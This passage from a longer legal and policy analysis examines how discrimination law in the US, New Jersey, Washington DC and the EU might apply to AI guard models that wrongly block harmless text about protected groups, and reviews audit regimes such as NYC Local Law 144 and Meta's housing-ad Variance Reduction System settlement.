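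A later ruling suggests that laws are more likely to survive a challenge when they do not depend on the content of speech. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit refused to block much of a California law against addictive feeds for children, according to Crowell & Moring's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025). It did block a provision on letting parents hide the number of likes, because it considered that provision content-based, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation*. A limit on error rates for texts about Muslims or women might face the same objection, because an inspector would have to read the texts to apply it. A company could still adopt such a limit voluntarily.

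### Guard models inside chatbots

No court appears to have decided whether these protections cover a guard model inside a chatbot. The closest ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output is speech. The suit was about the chatbot's messages, not anything a filter had blocked.

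Section 230 may apply differently when a guard model blocks a user's prompt than when it blocks an answer. Blocking a prompt excludes someone else's material, much as YouTube does when it removes a video. A blocked answer is harder to describe as another person's information, because the company's own model generated it. If the guard blocks the answer to a harmless question about transgender health, the user could therefore argue that the immunity does not apply. The user would still need to identify a law that the company had broken, and a claim under the Unruh Act would require proof of intent.

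By contrast, if a public school district or library installed a guard model that blocked supportive answers about gay people and let hostile ones through, pupils and readers could make the First Amendment argument that succeeded in Camdenton. The district there had not written the faulty lists, but it was responsible for continuing to use them.

### Why the YouTube chart failed

By August 2023 the *Newman* plaintiffs' chart compared 32 of their restricted videos with 58 unrestricted ones. Judge Chhabria called it "useless". Large corporations had posted 26 of the 58, and the complaint treated them as white without giving a good reason. Many of the paired videos had little in common. The plaintiffs compared a video accusing YouTube of sabotage with a tutorial on contacting YouTube's support staff, and a discussion of the casting in *The Little Mermaid* with a video of a man playing a holiday-themed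 video game. Another pair were both Donald Trump makeup tutorials, but the restricted one joked about the Ku Klux Klan.

In a few better comparisons, the judge could see no obvious difference between one plaintiff's boxing videos and the unrestricted ones, or between the fake wounds in two sets of Halloween make-up tutorials. But the chart did not show how YouTube had treated the same creators' other videos. YouTube might have restricted other, equally gruesome tutorials by the white creator and left some of the plaintiff's unrestricted.

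The plaintiffs had chosen the videos by their outcomes, so better pairs would not have solved this problem. Suppose Black creators and white creators have each posted 10,000 harmless videos, and a filter wrongly restricts 5 per cent of each group's videos. It restricts 500 from each group and leaves 9,500 alone. A lawyer could produce such a chart by picking 32 of the restricted videos by Black creators and 58 of the unrestricted videos by white creators. Picking restricted videos by white creators and unrestricted ones by Black creators would produce the opposite chart from the same filter.

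The Camdenton plaintiffs had also picked their 41 sites by outcome, but they ran the same sites through five other filters, so nobody could object that the sites being compared were different. They also had the DMOZ figure, which counted every site in a category, and the test of explicit sites, which showed that the district was not getting better protection in return.

YouTube's critics could have collected evidence of that kind, since any viewer can turn on Restricted Mode. They could have selected channels by a fixed rule, checked every video on them, and asked people who did not know the results to label the videos as suitable or unsuitable. They would probably have needed thousands of suitable videos from each group, and more if videos from the same channel were usually treated alike. Such a study could have made a breach of YouTube's promise more plausible, but Section 230 would still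 have been an obstacle to the Unruh Act claim.

The statements from 2017 were also poor evidence. Judge Chhabria could not tell where the complaint stopped quoting a Google vice president and began paraphrasing her, and he saw no reason to assume the algorithm was still materially the same. "In machine-learning years, four years is an eternity," he wrote. An audit that records the date and the model version would answer part of that objection. Sending the operator the results would establish what it knew and when, as the ACLU's two letters did in Camdenton.

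## Laws that judge online services by their effects: Washington DC, New Jersey and Europe

The creators who sued YouTube relied mainly on statutes that require proof of intent. Under laws in Washington DC, New Jersey and the European Union, a service open to the public can be liable for putting a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage, even if nobody intended it. No court appears to have applied any of these laws to a safety filter, so a claimant would have to argue by analogy from cases about college advertisements and electricity meters.

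Suppose a chatbot's guard model wrongly blocks 8 per cent of harmless questions about transgender health and 1 per cent of other harmless health questions. The guard passes the four-fifths rule, since pass rates of 92 and 99 per cent give an impact ratio of 0.93. None of the three legal systems applies that rule to services for the public, but each requires a comparison between groups of people, and these percentages compare types of question.

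### From questions to the people who ask them

A group's rate of wrongful blocks depends on how often its members ask about the subject. If a share *s* of their harmless health questions concerns transgender health, their false positive rate is

8% × *s* + 1% × (1 − *s*) = 1% + 7% × *s*.

The table applies this to a million harmless questions, again using invented figures. In this example, transgender users ask 1 per cent of the questions, and 30 per cent of their questions concern transgender health, compared with 0.5 per cent of everyone else's.

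| | Transgender users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless health questions | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Questions about transgender health | 3,000 | 4,950 |
| Of these, blocked | 240 | 396 |
| Other health questions blocked | 70 | 9,850 |
| **False positive rate** | 3.1% | 1.0% |

Transgender users are three times as likely as others to have a harmless question blocked. If they asked about transgender health no more often than other people did, the two groups' rates would be identical, however badly the guard handled the subject. People who are not transgender, such as parents, teachers and doctors, asked 62 per cent of the blocked questions about transgender health (396 of 636). An audit that counts identity mentions would find an eightfold gap, but it would not show how much of the burden falls on the people the law protects.

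An auditor can measure the 8 and 1 per cent figures with a set of test questions. Finding the 30 and 0.5 per cent figures requires knowing who the users are. Many companies don't record this, and many transgender people would not want them to. A survey of volunteers who share their chat histories might be the best available substitute.

### College advertisements in Washington DC

In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in the District of Columbia. The group's *Complaint* (2025) accuses Meta of racial discrimination in access to higher education. According to the summary in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, Meta delivers advertisements in two stages. Meta and the advertiser first choose a target audience, and Meta's algorithm then determines which of its members see the advertisement.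 The Center alleges that the second stage steers advertisements for for-profit colleges towards Black users and those for public colleges towards white users.

The people harmed in this account are readers who had written nothing themselves but missed information that somebody else had published. A filter that removed harmless posts about transgender health would harm transgender readers in a similar way.

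The District's Human Rights Act forbids a place of public accommodation to deny people "the full and equal enjoyment" of its services because of race or certain other characteristics. The Center sued under a consumer protection statute, which can cover violations of the Act by a business dealing with consumers. That statute also lets a public interest organisation sue on behalf of a class of consumers. Meta objected that the Center had not identified a suitable class, but Judge Yvonne Williams accepted Black Facebook and Instagram users in the District as the class. Allowing organisations to sue would matter for filters, because people rarely know which posts a filter has kept from them and so have little reason to sue.

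On 24 July 2025 Judge Williams allowed the whole case to proceed. Under the District's definition, a business can be a public accommodation "whether or not" it has a physical location there or charges for its services, which seems to include a free chatbot. She also rejected Meta's Section 230 defence, because the alleged harm came from the steering, not from the advertisements themselves.

*Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, a Brookings commentary on the ruling, explains the theory behind the claim. Useful advertisements are part of what users get from Meta in return for their data, so discriminatory delivery gives some users a worse service than others in return for the same data. The argument is easier to make about a chatbot, because its answers are the service.

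The ruling gives weaker support to a claim about unintended effects. Judge Williams required the Center to identify a specific practice and connect it to a disparity. She did not say how large the disparity had to be or consider any justification for it, and at that stage she had to assume the alleged facts were true. The Center also alleges that Meta steers advertisements by users' actual or perceived race, or by proxies for it, which is close to disparate treatment. By contrast, a guard model that reacts to the word "transgender" usually has no information about the user's gender.

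Older District law addresses unintended effects more directly. A separate clause of the Human Rights Act, which the order does not discuss, makes any practice unlawful if it has "the effect or consequence" of violating the Act. In *Gay Rights Coalition v. Georgetown University* (1987), the District's highest court read this clause to cover practices that disproportionately affect a protected group and lack an independent justification, regardless of intent.

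The Act's version of business necessity is also unusually strict. A business must prove that it could not operate without the practice, and it can't rely on higher costs, efficiency or customer preferences. In the hypothetical case, the company could probably show that a public chatbot needs some safety filter, but it would struggle to show that it could not operate with one that made fewer mistakes about transgender health. It also could not use advertisers' discomfort with the subject as a defence.

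Meta had until 14 August 2025 to answer the complaint. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc* still listed the case as ongoing that September, and no later ruling appears to have been reported. Other judges do not have to follow a trial court's order, so this one's importance will depend on what happens at trial or on appeal.

### New Jersey's burdens of proof

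The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025, the same month that the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own regulations. The rules set out the disparate impact test under the state's Law Against Discrimination, which protects gender identity, religion, race, sex and other characteristics. A claim against a place of public accommodation follows the same three steps as a Title VII claim, but the first two are worded more broadly. The complainant must first show that a practice "actually or predictably" has a disproportionately negative effect on members of a protected class. The business must then show that the practice is necessary to achieve a legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest at the core of what it does, and that the practice is effective in achieving it.

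Both sides need evidence that is "not hypothetical or speculative", and anecdotes are not enough by themselves. Survey data may count, which would help a complainant estimate how often transgender users ask about transgender health. The word "predictably" means a complainant can challenge a finalised practice before it begins. A company whose own tests showed the gap between 8 and 1 per cent could therefore face a claim before it released the chatbot, if there was also evidence about who would use it.

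In New Jersey housing cases, the landlord or lender has to prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists. The state's Division on Civil Rights gave several reasons for this rule, including that tenants and borrowers seldom have access to information about a company's policies and the options it considered. The ACLU of New Jersey wanted defendants to bear the same burden in every field, particularly for automated tools, but the Division found no precedent for this outside housing. The argument about access to information applies at least as well to AI safety filters, since outsiders can rarely test a filter at other settings.

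The Division refused to define how large an effect must be. Business groups had asked it to require a significant effect, and an advocacy group for parents had asked for a definition. The Division replied that people could misread any fixed standard as "a categorical threshold below which discrimination is permitted". An impact ratio of 0.98 between transgender and other users would therefore not defeat the claim. This flexibility suits a tribunal that has heard all the evidence, but it is less useful to an engineer who has to decide before release whether a gap is small enough.

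### "Equally effective" alternatives

The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Disparate Impact Discrimination Rule Notice of Proposal* (2024) would have required an alternative to be "equally effective". The Division dropped those words after the ACLU and the state bar association objected. It explained that an alternative can qualify even if it is somewhat less efficient or more expensive. The federal Office of Legal Counsel takes the opposite position.

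For a filter, lower efficiency could mean slower answers, a larger computing bill or dangerous advice getting through more often. The first two fit the Division's explanation well. It is much less clear that a tribunal would make a company accept the third, because an alternative must still achieve the interest that justified the filter.

A company that buys its guard model must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that the product complies. The proposed rules included an example suggesting that an employer who had taken such steps would not be liable for a biased algorithm. The Division deleted the example and explained that taking reasonable steps is required but is not a complete defence. A chatbot company could therefore be liable for errors in a guard model it bought, even if it had tested the model carefully.

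### Automated tools and online places

All of the rules' detailed examples of automated tools concern employment, but the Division confirmed that the rules cover such tools in every field to which the Law Against Discrimination applies. In one example, which is close to the problem of identity mentions, a hiring tool trained on the records of a mostly white and male workforce might give a lower score to a CV that lists "women's field hockey" or "Black Student Alliance". A word on a CV usually describes the person who wrote it, so penalising it harms mostly members of the group, but a question to a chatbot may be about the user, the user's child or a character in a novel.

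New Jersey law is less certain than the District's on whether an online service is a place of public accommodation. The rules adopt the definition in the Law Against Discrimination, which gives a non-exhaustive list of mostly physical places, such as hotels and shops. New Jersey courts have interpreted "place" broadly. In 1974 an appeal court held that the law covered Little League baseball although it had no fixed premises, and in 1999 the state's Supreme Court took the same approach to the Boy Scouts. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the second decision on First Amendment grounds. A chatbot open to everyone could well qualify under the New Jersey courts' reasoning, but this appears unsettled.

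A school is a clearer case, because the rules expressly apply to educational institutions that operate as public accommodations. If a New Jersey public school gave its pupils the hypothetical chatbot, a transgender pupil could challenge the guard model without evidence like that in Camdenton, which helped show what the school board thought about gay or transgender people. The school would have a strong interest in protecting pupils from dangerous medical advice, but it would still need evidence that the guard stopped such advice. The pupil could then point to another guard that stopped about as much while blocking fewer harmless questions.

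The rules also adopt the federal Uniform Guidelines as non-binding guidance for hiring and contract bids. New Jersey could keep the four-fifths rule in those fields after the EEOC abandons it. But the Division promised to apply the Guidelines to the same extent as federal agencies do, and it did not explain what would happen if those agencies stopped applying them.

### Texas and the federal government

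Texas, by contrast, has a law based on intent. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Under the Act, a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself to demonstrate an intent to discriminate". Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act.

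The hypothetical guard model's error rates alone would not violate the Texas law, whether the attorney general counted questions or people. Because the restriction covers a gap only "by itself", the attorney general could still use the gap as evidence alongside other facts, such as an email from a manager who wanted less discussion of transgender people. The restriction applies only to claims under this Act, so a Texas employer that uses AI to choose staff can still face a disparate impact claim under Title VII.

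In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order criticised a Colorado statute on algorithmic discrimination, on the ground that it might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. This objection is weak against a rule about wrongful blocks, because unblocking a harmless question does not require a false answer. An executive order also cannot repeal a state's civil rights law, and New Jersey's rules interpret a general statute that is much older than AI.

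### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

European lawyers call disparate impact "indirect discrimination". EU directives define it as an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" that would put a protected group at a "particular disadvantage", unless it has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving that aim are "appropriate and necessary".

For services to the public, EU Directive 2000/43 bans discrimination by racial or ethnic origin, and Directive 2004/113 bans discrimination by sex. The EU's general ban on discrimination by religion, disability, age and sexual orientation applies only to employment. A 2008 proposal to extend it to services has stalled because every member government must agree to it. Some member countries protect more groups in their own laws. A filter that wrongly blocked questions about Ramadan would therefore mostly fall under national law, unless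 the claimant could show a disadvantage based on ethnic origin.

Transgender people may be able to rely on the sex discrimination directive. The EU's Court of Justice held in *P v S* (1996) that dismissing someone for gender reassignment is sex discrimination, but protection is less certain for transgender people who do not transition medically. The directive excludes education and "the content of media and advertising". The company could argue that a chatbot's answers are media content, and a user could reply that the complaint is about being refused a service. No court appears to have ruled on either argument.

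No directive sets a numerical threshold for a particular disadvantage. The Court of Justice decided *Seymour-Smith* (1999) under an older definition. In that case, 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women met a condition for bringing unfair dismissal claims, an impact ratio of 0.89. The Court did not think these figures alone showed that a considerably smaller percentage of women met the condition, but it added that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for a long time. The newer definition is more favourable to claimants because it also covers disadvantages that a practice "would" cause, so they do not always need statistics.

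### The grocer and the electricity meters

Anelia Nikolova ran a grocer's shop in a mainly Roma district of Dupnitsa, in Bulgaria. In 1999 and 2000 the electricity company put the district's meters on pylons, six to seven metres above the ground, to stop people tampering with them. In other districts it installed them at 1.7 metres. Nikolova was not Roma, but she could not read her meter either, and she suspected the company was overcharging her.

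In *CHEZ* (C-83/14, 2015), the Court of Justice held that the claimant could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination, because the ban also protects people outside the ethnic group concerned who suffer the disadvantage alongside its members. The Court left it to the Bulgarian court to decide whether the challenged practice was direct or indirect discrimination. It held that a disadvantage does not have to be serious or obvious to qualify as indirect discrimination.

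The company treated every customer in the district as a likely cheat, including those who had never tampered with a meter, much as an overbroad filter may treat every sentence containing a group's name as likely abuse. The Court accepted that preventing fraud and protecting the network were legitimate aims. The company had argued that tampering in the district was common knowledge, but the Court required objective evidence of it. The Court also noted that other electricity companies had abandoned high meters for other methods.

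European law adds a step that the American test lacks. A practice is unlawful if its harm is out of proportion to its aim, even if no other method would work as well. The Court indicated that the high meters would probably fail this step, because they stigmatised a whole district and kept people from checking their consumption. The chatbot company would therefore have to show both that no better guard model existed and that the danger it prevented outweighed the refusal of one in twelve harmless questions about transgender health.

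### Can anyone whose text is blocked complain?

The closest parallel to Nikolova is a mother whose question about her transgender daughter's medication is blocked. She gets the same refusal as transgender users, for the same reason, and not being transgender should not defeat her claim. In *Bervidi* (2025), the Court of Justice extended similar protection to an employee who cared for a disabled child, although that case concerned employment and a close family relationship.

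The reasoning probably does not extend to everyone who mentions a group. Nikolova suffered a disadvantage together with her Roma neighbours, so the reasoning requires that members of the protected group be disadvantaged too. Suppose a filter on a Portuguese gardening forum wrongly blocks posts about the Sámi, an Arctic people, and the forum has no Sámi users. A gardener who wants to discuss Sámi uses of plants can reasonably complain that the filter is inaccurate. But it is hard to see which Sámi people share the gardener's disadvantage, unless a court also counted the harm to people whose culture nobody on the forum can discuss.

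Nikolova's district was mainly Roma, but 62 per cent of the blocked chatbot questions about transgender health came from people who are not transgender. A court that considered only who made up most of the people affected might therefore find no particular disadvantage to transgender users, even though they were three times as likely to be blocked. Comparing rates, as the Court of Justice did in *Seymour-Smith*, would reveal that difference. It is the better method, because a small minority could otherwise almost never show that a practice disadvantaged it.

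If the reasoning did extend to the mother, it would also be hard to exclude a user who dislikes transgender people and asks a harmless but sceptical question about the evidence for a treatment. The refusal would be the same, and the ruling in *CHEZ* did not depend on Nikolova's opinion of her neighbours. This is an advantage for an audit, because a reference label of "harmless" should not depend on whether the writer is sympathetic.

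Britain's Equality Act 2010 uses the same idea of a particular disadvantage and lets a service justify the practice that causes it as "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". The Act protects people who are proposing to undergo, are undergoing or have undergone gender reassignment. Since January 2024 it has also allowed claims by people outside the protected group who suffer substantively the same disadvantage, which preserves the result in *CHEZ* after Britain left the EU. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), a case about a civil service exam, the UK Supreme Court held that claimants do not have to explain why a practice disadvantages their group. Users of the chatbot would therefore not have to find out why the guard reacts to questions about transgender health. Their claim might still fail because the Act's rules on services exempt "content services", a communications-law term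 that covers supplying material over an electronic network, and a chatbot company could argue that it provides such a service.

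## Three audit duties already tried: hiring tools, housing ads and European error reports

The discrimination laws in the previous section usually take effect when somebody complains. An audit duty requires every company it covers to produce a figure, whether or not anyone has complained. New York City requires employers to publish impact ratios for automated hiring tools. From 2023 to 2026, a court settlement limited how far the audience for a housing ad on Facebook could differ from the people eligible to see it. The European Union requires large platforms to publish error rates for automated moderation, which is the closest of the three to an audit of safety filters. Under each duty, a company can improve its figure without treating anyone better.

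### Impact ratios in New York

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and has enforced it since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. For tools that select people, the city's rules use the same impact ratio of selection rates as the 1978 federal Guidelines.

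Many tools give each candidate a score instead. The auditor then works out each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who score above the median for everyone in the data:

impact ratio = scoring rate for the group ÷ scoring rate for the highest-scoring group.

Auditors calculate these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. They do not have to check how a tool treats Muslims, disabled people or transgender people.

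The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that published a ratio of 0.4 would have complied. A rejected candidate could still use that figure in a disparate impact claim.

A ratio taken at the median can also miss a larger gap among the highest scorers. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 540 of the men and 460 of the women are above the median. The published ratio is 0.85. If the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 60 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.67. The problem would be worse for a safety filter. Half of all texts score above the median, but a tolerable filter blocks only a small share of texts, so the median ratio would show almost nothing about differences in blocking.

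Employers and auditors also have some choice over the data. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the law lets them leave out certain periods if they disclose it, and the rules let auditors decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so the average can hide one employer's bad results. A filter sold to hundreds of websites would present the same problem.

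Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), whose firm Eticas sells these audits, find the rules inadequate. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, they describe software that Eticas built to automate the calculations, and they list the impact ratio itself and the reliability of the data among the problems they met. Eticas sells a broader audit, however, so it has an interest in finding that the legal minimum is not enough.

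### Few published audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the required notice to candidates.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only to tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have concluded that its tool falls outside the definition, or might be ignoring the law. The study's title refers to this ambiguity.

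Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that even-handed, but employers also had a reason not to publish bad results. A published ratio below 0.8 gives rejected candidates evidence for a lawsuit. An employer that publishes nothing risks a fine only if the city notices, and the fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one.

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and judged it "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one. City staff had particular trouble when an employer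 disclosed neither its use of AI nor an audit, according to a Comptroller's newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

Filters are easier to detect than hiring tools because users can see when a service refuses a prompt or removes a post. An audit duty could cover every filter above a certain size, without letting operators decide whether the duty applies to theirs.

### The Meta settlement

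In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta over housing ads. It alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics, such as race and sex, in selecting which users received an ad. The complaint claimed both disparate treatment and disparate impact, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled within a week. It paid $115,054, then the maximum civil penalty under the Fair Housing Act, and agreed to build what the parties called the Variance Reduction System.

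Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), the eligible audience for an ad is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is everyone in that group who is shown the ad at least once. The settlement compares the two audiences in impressions, the number of times users see an ad, and gives more weight to eligible users who see more ads.

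The measure of the gap, which the settlement calls variance, has little to do with variance in statistics. For each group, take the difference between its share of the eligible audience and its share of the actual one, ignoring the sign. Then add up the differences and halve the total:

variance = ½ × the sum of |eligible share − actual share| over all groups.

If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, but men receive 40 per cent of the impressions and women 60 per cent, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10) = 10 per cent. Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions from women to men to match the eligible audience.

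The system is designed to shrink this gap while an ad is running. Ads on Meta's platforms compete in an automated auction for each chance to be shown to a user. Meta scores each ad by multiplying its bid by the estimated probability that the user will respond, then adding a quality score. If women are receiving too large a share of a housing ad's impressions, the system changes the bids to slow delivery to women or speed up delivery to men.

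The software that adjusts the bids works from a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the gap, without receiving any individual's race or sex. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that if the system succeeds, the effect is the same as if it had used those characteristics directly. The system is therefore a doubtful model for anyone worried about disparate treatment, because its purpose was to change the racial balance of an audience, the kind of aim the Office of Legal Counsel objects to in employment.

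### Limits that small groups can fall through

The parties agreed on two limits for the gap, 10 per cent and 5 per cent, and on the share of advertisements that had to stay within each. A limit on the total gap does little to protect a small group, as the invented examples below show. The impact ratio compares the group's impressions, relative to its share of the eligible audience, with the same measure for everyone else.

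| Group's share of the eligible audience | Group's share of impressions | Variance | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.82 |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 5% | 5% | 0.47 |
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 0 |

All four advertisements meet the 10 per cent limit, including the one that nobody in the smaller group sees. The 5 per cent limit is close to the four-fifths rule when two groups are the same size, but it becomes far more lenient as one group shrinks. If an auditor applied such a limit to the mix of users whose posts a filter lets through, the filter could block every post by transgender users and barely affect the result. A filter audit should therefore compare the share of each group's posts that the filter blocks.

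### Estimating race without recording it

Meta did not store users' race, so it had to estimate it for the calculation. It used a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines two facts from the US census: how common a surname is in each racial group, and where members of each group live. For a given surname and ZIP code, the probability of each race is proportional to

P(race, given the surname) × P(living in the ZIP code, given the race).

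Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. One in 8,000 Black Americans lives in a certain ZIP code, and one in 10,000 white Americans. The probability that a person with that surname in that ZIP code is Black is

(0.5 ÷ 8,000) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 8,000 + 0.5 ÷ 10,000) = 56 per cent.

Meta assigned a person to a group if the probability exceeded 50 per cent, so it would count everyone with this surname and ZIP code as Black, although 44 in 100 of them are white. With a cut-off of 60 per cent, Meta would count all of them as unknown and leave them out. Meta also added random noise to the totals for each group, so that nobody could infer an individual's race from them.

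These choices can affect whether a company meets its targets. Guidehouse, the consultancy that reviewed Meta's compliance, tested the choices on about 10,000 synthetic people with names and ZIP codes based on census data, and published the results in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023).

| Cut-off for assigning race | Noise added | Advertisements within the 10% limit | Advertisements within the 5% limit |
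|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | No | 96.0% | 54.2% |
| 50% | Yes | 85.3% | 32.9% |
| 60% | No | 59.5% | 12.9% |

The noise made Meta's results look worse, so it did not help the company in this test. The cut-off mattered more. Guidehouse measured its effect by comparing its own noise-free results at 60 per cent with Meta's noisy results at 50 per cent, but that comparison understates the effect. Without noise in either calculation, raising the cut-off from 50 to 60 per cent reduces the share of advertisements within the 10 per cent limit by more than a third.

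Guidehouse accepted Meta's choice of 50 per cent because that figure is common in research and in the financial industry. But anything from 50 to 60 per cent counts as good practice in the same literature, and Meta's choice was at the favourable end of that range. The synthetic data may exaggerate the difference, since real advertisements reach larger audiences. Even so, an audit standard should fix the estimation method before anyone calculates a result.

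Meta's method relies on surnames and ZIP codes, which would be of limited use to a filter's operator. They can't identify transgender people and are poor evidence of religion. A company that sells a filter to other businesses may receive only the text, without the user's name or address. Such a company can't use Meta's method, but it can count mentions of identity groups or ask volunteers about themselves.

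### The targets and the reviewer

A letter to the court from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out targets that rose in three stages during 2023 and then stayed there until the settlement ended. The table gives the first and final targets for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, which were the vast majority, beside the results in the first and fifth reports. The later results are from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

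| Gap measured | First target | Result, January–April 2023 | Final target | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in both periods, and its results improved. The targets still allowed 19 per cent of these advertisements to exceed the 10 per cent limit for race.

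Meta proposed Guidehouse as reviewer and paid its fees, with the Justice Department's consent. The settlement barred any firm that had worked for either side on the matter. Guidehouse recalculated all the results from totals that Meta had supplied and found no difference from Meta's, which shows only that Meta did the final arithmetic correctly. Guidehouse also ran synthetic data through the earlier steps, but it did not place any advertisements to see who received them.

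By its fifth report, Guidehouse had made six observations about the method. For example, Meta left out some impressions because it did not know the user's sex or ZIP code, and some of its samples of the eligible audience were smaller than planned. Guidehouse calculated that the combined problems it found in the 2024 data were too small to have changed the outcome.

If Meta had missed a target, it would have had to explain the failure and describe how it would do better, but it would not have been fined automatically. If it had missed the targets in two consecutive periods, the parties could have entered a dispute process that might have ended in court.

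### Three ways to meet the targets without helping anyone

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) showed that the settlement would have let Meta meet the targets without giving more people a chance to see housing ads. It did not show that Meta deliberately exploited this.

The settlement counts impressions, not people. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, an advertisement that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. A filter audit that counted posts could go wrong in a similar way. A few prolific users with no blocked posts could make a group's error rate look low while the filter blocked posts from most of the group's other members.

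The targets also count every advertisement equally, whatever its reach. The researchers illustrated the consequences with nearly 33,000 political advertisements, because Meta publishes their reach. The largest 19 per cent received 78.9 per cent of all impressions. If housing advertisements follow the same pattern, Meta could have met its 81 per cent target for race by correcting only the smaller ones, leaving nearly four fifths of impressions uncorrected. A company with filters in 100 products could meet the same target by improving only the 81 least popular. The researchers suggest separate targets for large and small advertisers, and a filter standard could do the same for more and less popular products.

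A company can close a gap between groups by treating the better-treated group worse, which philosophers and lawyers call levelling down. If a filter wrongly blocks 5 per cent of harmless texts about one group and 10 per cent of those about another, its operator could close the gap by raising the lower rate to 10 per cent. A standard that limits the gap therefore needs a separate limit on each group's error rate.

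The researchers also tested the system from outside. They ran pairs of identical advertisements and declared only one in each pair as a housing ad, which switched the system on. They chose subjects likely to attract uneven audiences, such as golf and a hair product associated with Black women, and targeted voters in North Carolina, whose race and sex appear in public records. They measured the gap by race in 18 pairs, and in every one it was above 10 per cent with the system off and below 10 per cent with it on.

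The method is partly circular. The researchers could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them by averaging the audiences of the ads run with the system on. Those ads were bound to be fairly close to their own average. But the system also drew ads for very different products towards a similar audience, as it was supposed to.

Across all 36 pairs, advertisements with the system on reached 9.8 per cent fewer people for the same budget, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.0 per cent more. In four of six tests with the hair product, both groups compared saw less of the advertisement. The researchers found that another method could reach more people in every group at a lower cost, so the loss was avoidable.

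The same experiment provides the best evidence that a numerical target made a difference. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit advertisements, for which it had no legal targets. The hair advertisement's audience was 43 to 44 per cent Black when the researchers declared it as housing, and 55 to 60 per cent Black when they declared it as employment or credit. The second range is not far below the 60 to 65 per cent with the system off. They tested only one advertisement, on three audiences, but the result is a reason to be wary of voluntary audit standards, because a company can say that it applies the same system everywhere while applying it much more weakly where it has no legal target.

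### After the settlement

Meta's duty to meet the targets and pay for a reviewer ended with the settlement on 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced what happened to the Variance Reduction System afterwards. Meta's help page still treated housing as a special category of advertisement in August 2026, according to changes recorded by ConductAtlas (2026), but those changes do not mention the system.

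The U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviews that cover only the first 20 months of a period of more than 41 months. A permanent duty, such as New York's, avoids this gap in the public record in principle.

### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

Content moderation during the May 2021 fighting between Israel and Hamas had already shown why error rates should be broken down by language. Many Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, asked for an independent examination of whether moderation in Arabic and Hebrew, including automated moderation, was biased. Meta commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), according to Meta's *Israel Palestine HRDD Implementation update 2025* (2025). BSR (2022) interviewed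 Meta's staff and people affected by its decisions, and analysed company data on human and automated moderation in both languages.

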